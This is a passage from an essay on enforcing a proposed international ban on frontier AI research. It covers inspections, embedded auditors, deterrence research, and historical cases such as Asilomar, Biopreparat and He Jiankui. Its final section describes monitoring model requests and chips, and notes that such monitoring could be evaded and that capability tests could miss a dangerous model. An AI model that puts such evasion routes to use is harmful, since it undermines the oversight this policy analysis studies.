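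Interviews with researchers have a similar weakness. A researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors, but a researcher in a secret state programme is unlikely to reveal it in front of that government.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one. The AI agreement is weaker because its executive council must approve each inspection unanimously. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Doing so would make the other country suspicious but would not give it proof of a violation.

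A covert project might test ideas on a small hidden cluster and then try to use a large monitored one for the full training run. Inspectors could catch it there by checking the training code for previously unknown methods. This would not work if the project had its own large data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

Inspectors know where to find established companies. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside them, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Software could scan all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its trade secrets. Companies would also register research plans in advance and submit results before publication. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but would also make it harder for a company to claim it had misunderstood the rules.

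Research on corporate crime supports using several of these measures together. Schell-Busey (2016), in *What Works?*, pooled 58 studies and found that laws and punishments alone had no significant deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory policy had a significant but inconsistent effect, while combinations of measures consistently deterred offending.

Rogue academics would be much harder to monitor. Eight H100s were enough to develop about half of the methods in Barnett's sample, and the agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. Inspectors would depend largely on academics revealing their own work, for example by publishing it for ideological reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI agency could do the same. But other people could have copied a paper by the time the agency found it. The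 limits on chips would then be the main protection, since a reader could not openly use the method in a large training run.

### How much research would continue

Scher speculatively estimates that only 1 to 10 per cent of frontier AI research would survive a ban. The estimate is of total effort, which may be a poor guide to what the remaining researchers could achieve. If 30,000 people now do relevant work, 300 to 3,000 would remain. That group could include all of the few hundred people the drafters consider critical, if a government recruited them for a secret programme.

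The effect on progress also depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Suppose that methods now become three times as efficient each year, and let e be the share of effort that remains. The time needed for another threefold gain is:

years = 1 ÷ eᵃ

If progress is proportional to effort, a is 1. If much of the present work is duplication, a is smaller, and 0.5 is used here as an example:

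| Effort remaining | Years for a threefold gain, a = 1 | Years for a threefold gain, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 |

The drafters want a halt that could last for decades. Over 20 years, methods would improve by about 25 per cent in the slowest of these cases and about a thousandfold in the fastest, so Scher's range covers both a ban that works and one that fails. Progress might be slower than the table shows, because secret groups could not read each other's papers or easily test their ideas at large scale.

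### Certainty and severity of punishment

Scher expects compliance partly because of research by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. In *Deterrence*, Nagin (2013) found that making long prison sentences longer has at most a modest deterrent effect. In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, he concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024) likewise ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

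Nagin describes an experiment in which an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue court fines. By contrast, longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction, but Nagin notes that the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

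Nagin suggests that being caught matters so much because people who are arrested can lose friends, work and standing whatever the sentence. A well-paid researcher with a reputation would have a lot to lose, so scientists might be easier to deter than the offenders in most of these studies. But the studies did not cover scientists who believe their work is right, or governments.

A researcher who publishes banned work under her own name is almost certain to be identified. Suppose she has a 90 per cent chance of a one-year prison sentence, while someone working in secret has a 5 per cent chance of an 18-year sentence. The expected sentence is 0.9 years in both cases, but Nagin's evidence suggests that the more likely punishment deters much better. A moderate penalty may therefore be enough to deter researchers who publish openly. It would not stop an author who accepts punishment for a cause,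 posts anonymously or lives in a country outside the agreement.

Staff in a covert state programme have little reason to fear prosecution by the government that employs them, and may be punished for refusing to take part. Other countries would have to deter the government itself, with sanctions or the threat of an attack on its data centres. Harsher threats would add little if the government's leaders thought nobody would find the programme, so the evidence favours spending on whistleblowers and intelligence over longer prison sentences.

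### Recombinant DNA, Biopreparat and He Jiankui

In 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to voluntarily pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume but prohibited some experiments as too dangerous, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

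According to the forum post *Restricting Dangerous Research*, the pause reduced this research but did not stop it, because Soviet scientists continued their experiments. The post gives no source for the Soviet work and no measure of the reduction. Even so, the pause is good evidence that scientists will obey a restriction without inspectors or penalties if it is short and they help write the rules that follow. In January 2012, flu researchers similarly stopped some H5N1 experiments for a planned 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year. Neither case shows that scientists would give up their field for decades.

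The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and kept a secret weapons programme for two more decades. The post says that Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the programme, employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus. President Boris Yeltsin publicly confirmed the deception in 1992.

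Biopreparat is a warning against relying on whistleblowers, because a very large staff kept its secret for many years. Many employees may not have known the full purpose of their work, and Soviet citizens could not freely go abroad. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, told British intelligence about the programme only after he defected in 1989. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Other countries had no right to inspect the site to check this explanation, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the UN Security Council. The AI agreement's unanimity rule would give the United States and China a similar power to obstruct.

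The Chinese scientist He Jiankui defied a restriction on his own initiative when he edited the genes of human embryos and had doctors implant them, which led to the birth of three babies. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019) reported that a court in Shenzhen sentenced him on 30 December 2019 to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The court also convicted two colleagues. All three received lifetime bans from reproductive medicine, according to Chemistry World.

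He Jiankui forged documents to pass ethics review and misled the doctors, who did not know that the embryos were edited, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. This is a problem for any system based on paperwork. Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no banned research is under way, but the doctors could have signed one honestly and been wrong. A resident auditor who examined the work itself would have been harder to deceive.

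The case also shows that the certainty of detection does not always deter. The court said that He Jiankui had acted for "personal fame and gain", and fame required making the experiment public. He announced the first births himself in November 2018, so he can hardly have expected to escape notice. The law was unclear, so he may have expected praise instead of prison. The court convicted him of illegal medical practice, and China did not make implanting edited embryos a specific crime until 2021. His punishment may have warned other scientists, but it came after the babies were born.

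### Surveillance, boundaries and escape abroad

Opponents of a research ban object that governments would have to watch scientists who had done nothing wrong. The agreement would let inspectors interview researchers and monitor where they worked, and Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty would also have inspectors monitor researchers' whereabouts. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He prefers whistleblower schemes, which intrude little, and automated checks that involve a person only when they find something suspicious.

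The drafters reply that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling it. They would limit the inspectors' powers, make inspections more transparent and divide control among several countries. This reply will persuade people who think superintelligence is likely soon. Someone who doubts that would see a definite loss of privacy in exchange for protection from a remote danger.

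The boundaries of the ban are also vague. The agreement restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", but scientists often cannot tell in advance where an idea will lead, as Scher concedes. His paper leaves open which research a government should ban. Under the agreement, researchers could ask the international body for a ruling, and the body could revise its definitions as the field changed. Careful researchers would probably avoid any work that might be covered, so the ban could deter more research than it prohibits. In the United States, it would also face constitutional limits on restraining publication.

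A national ban could send the work abroad. The drafters estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want worldwide enforcement. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement and could sanction those countries. As a last resort, members could launch cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

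Refusing to supply chips would put strong pressure on a country that needed thousands of them, but it would do little against a few people who already had enough hardware. The drafters think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large underground project, but they accept that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

### AI systems that do the research

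A ban that relies on researchers' fear of prison becomes less effective if AI systems do the research. In 2025 the drafters wrote that existing systems did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. By June 2026 Scher expected AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. A covert project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any scientists, so few people could defect or inform on it.

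Scher thinks close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people, which helps inspectors. Companies could check every request to a model for signs of banned research, or allow their chips to run only approved models. But users might disguise the work, and the checks would apply only to monitored chips. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so monitoring would have to cover almost all chips.

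Governments could instead try to stop developers from building models that can do AI research. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research ability. The tests could miss a dangerous model, because nobody can yet reliably determine the full extent of a model's abilities. Developers would also have to stop anyone from publishing or stealing the weights of existing research-capable models.

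The drafters conclude that governments should act soon, since a ban becomes harder to enforce as models improve and chips spread. An opponent could conclude from the same facts that it is already too late. Who is right depends largely on the capabilities of models already outside their developers' control, because inspectors could not recall open weights from private computers.
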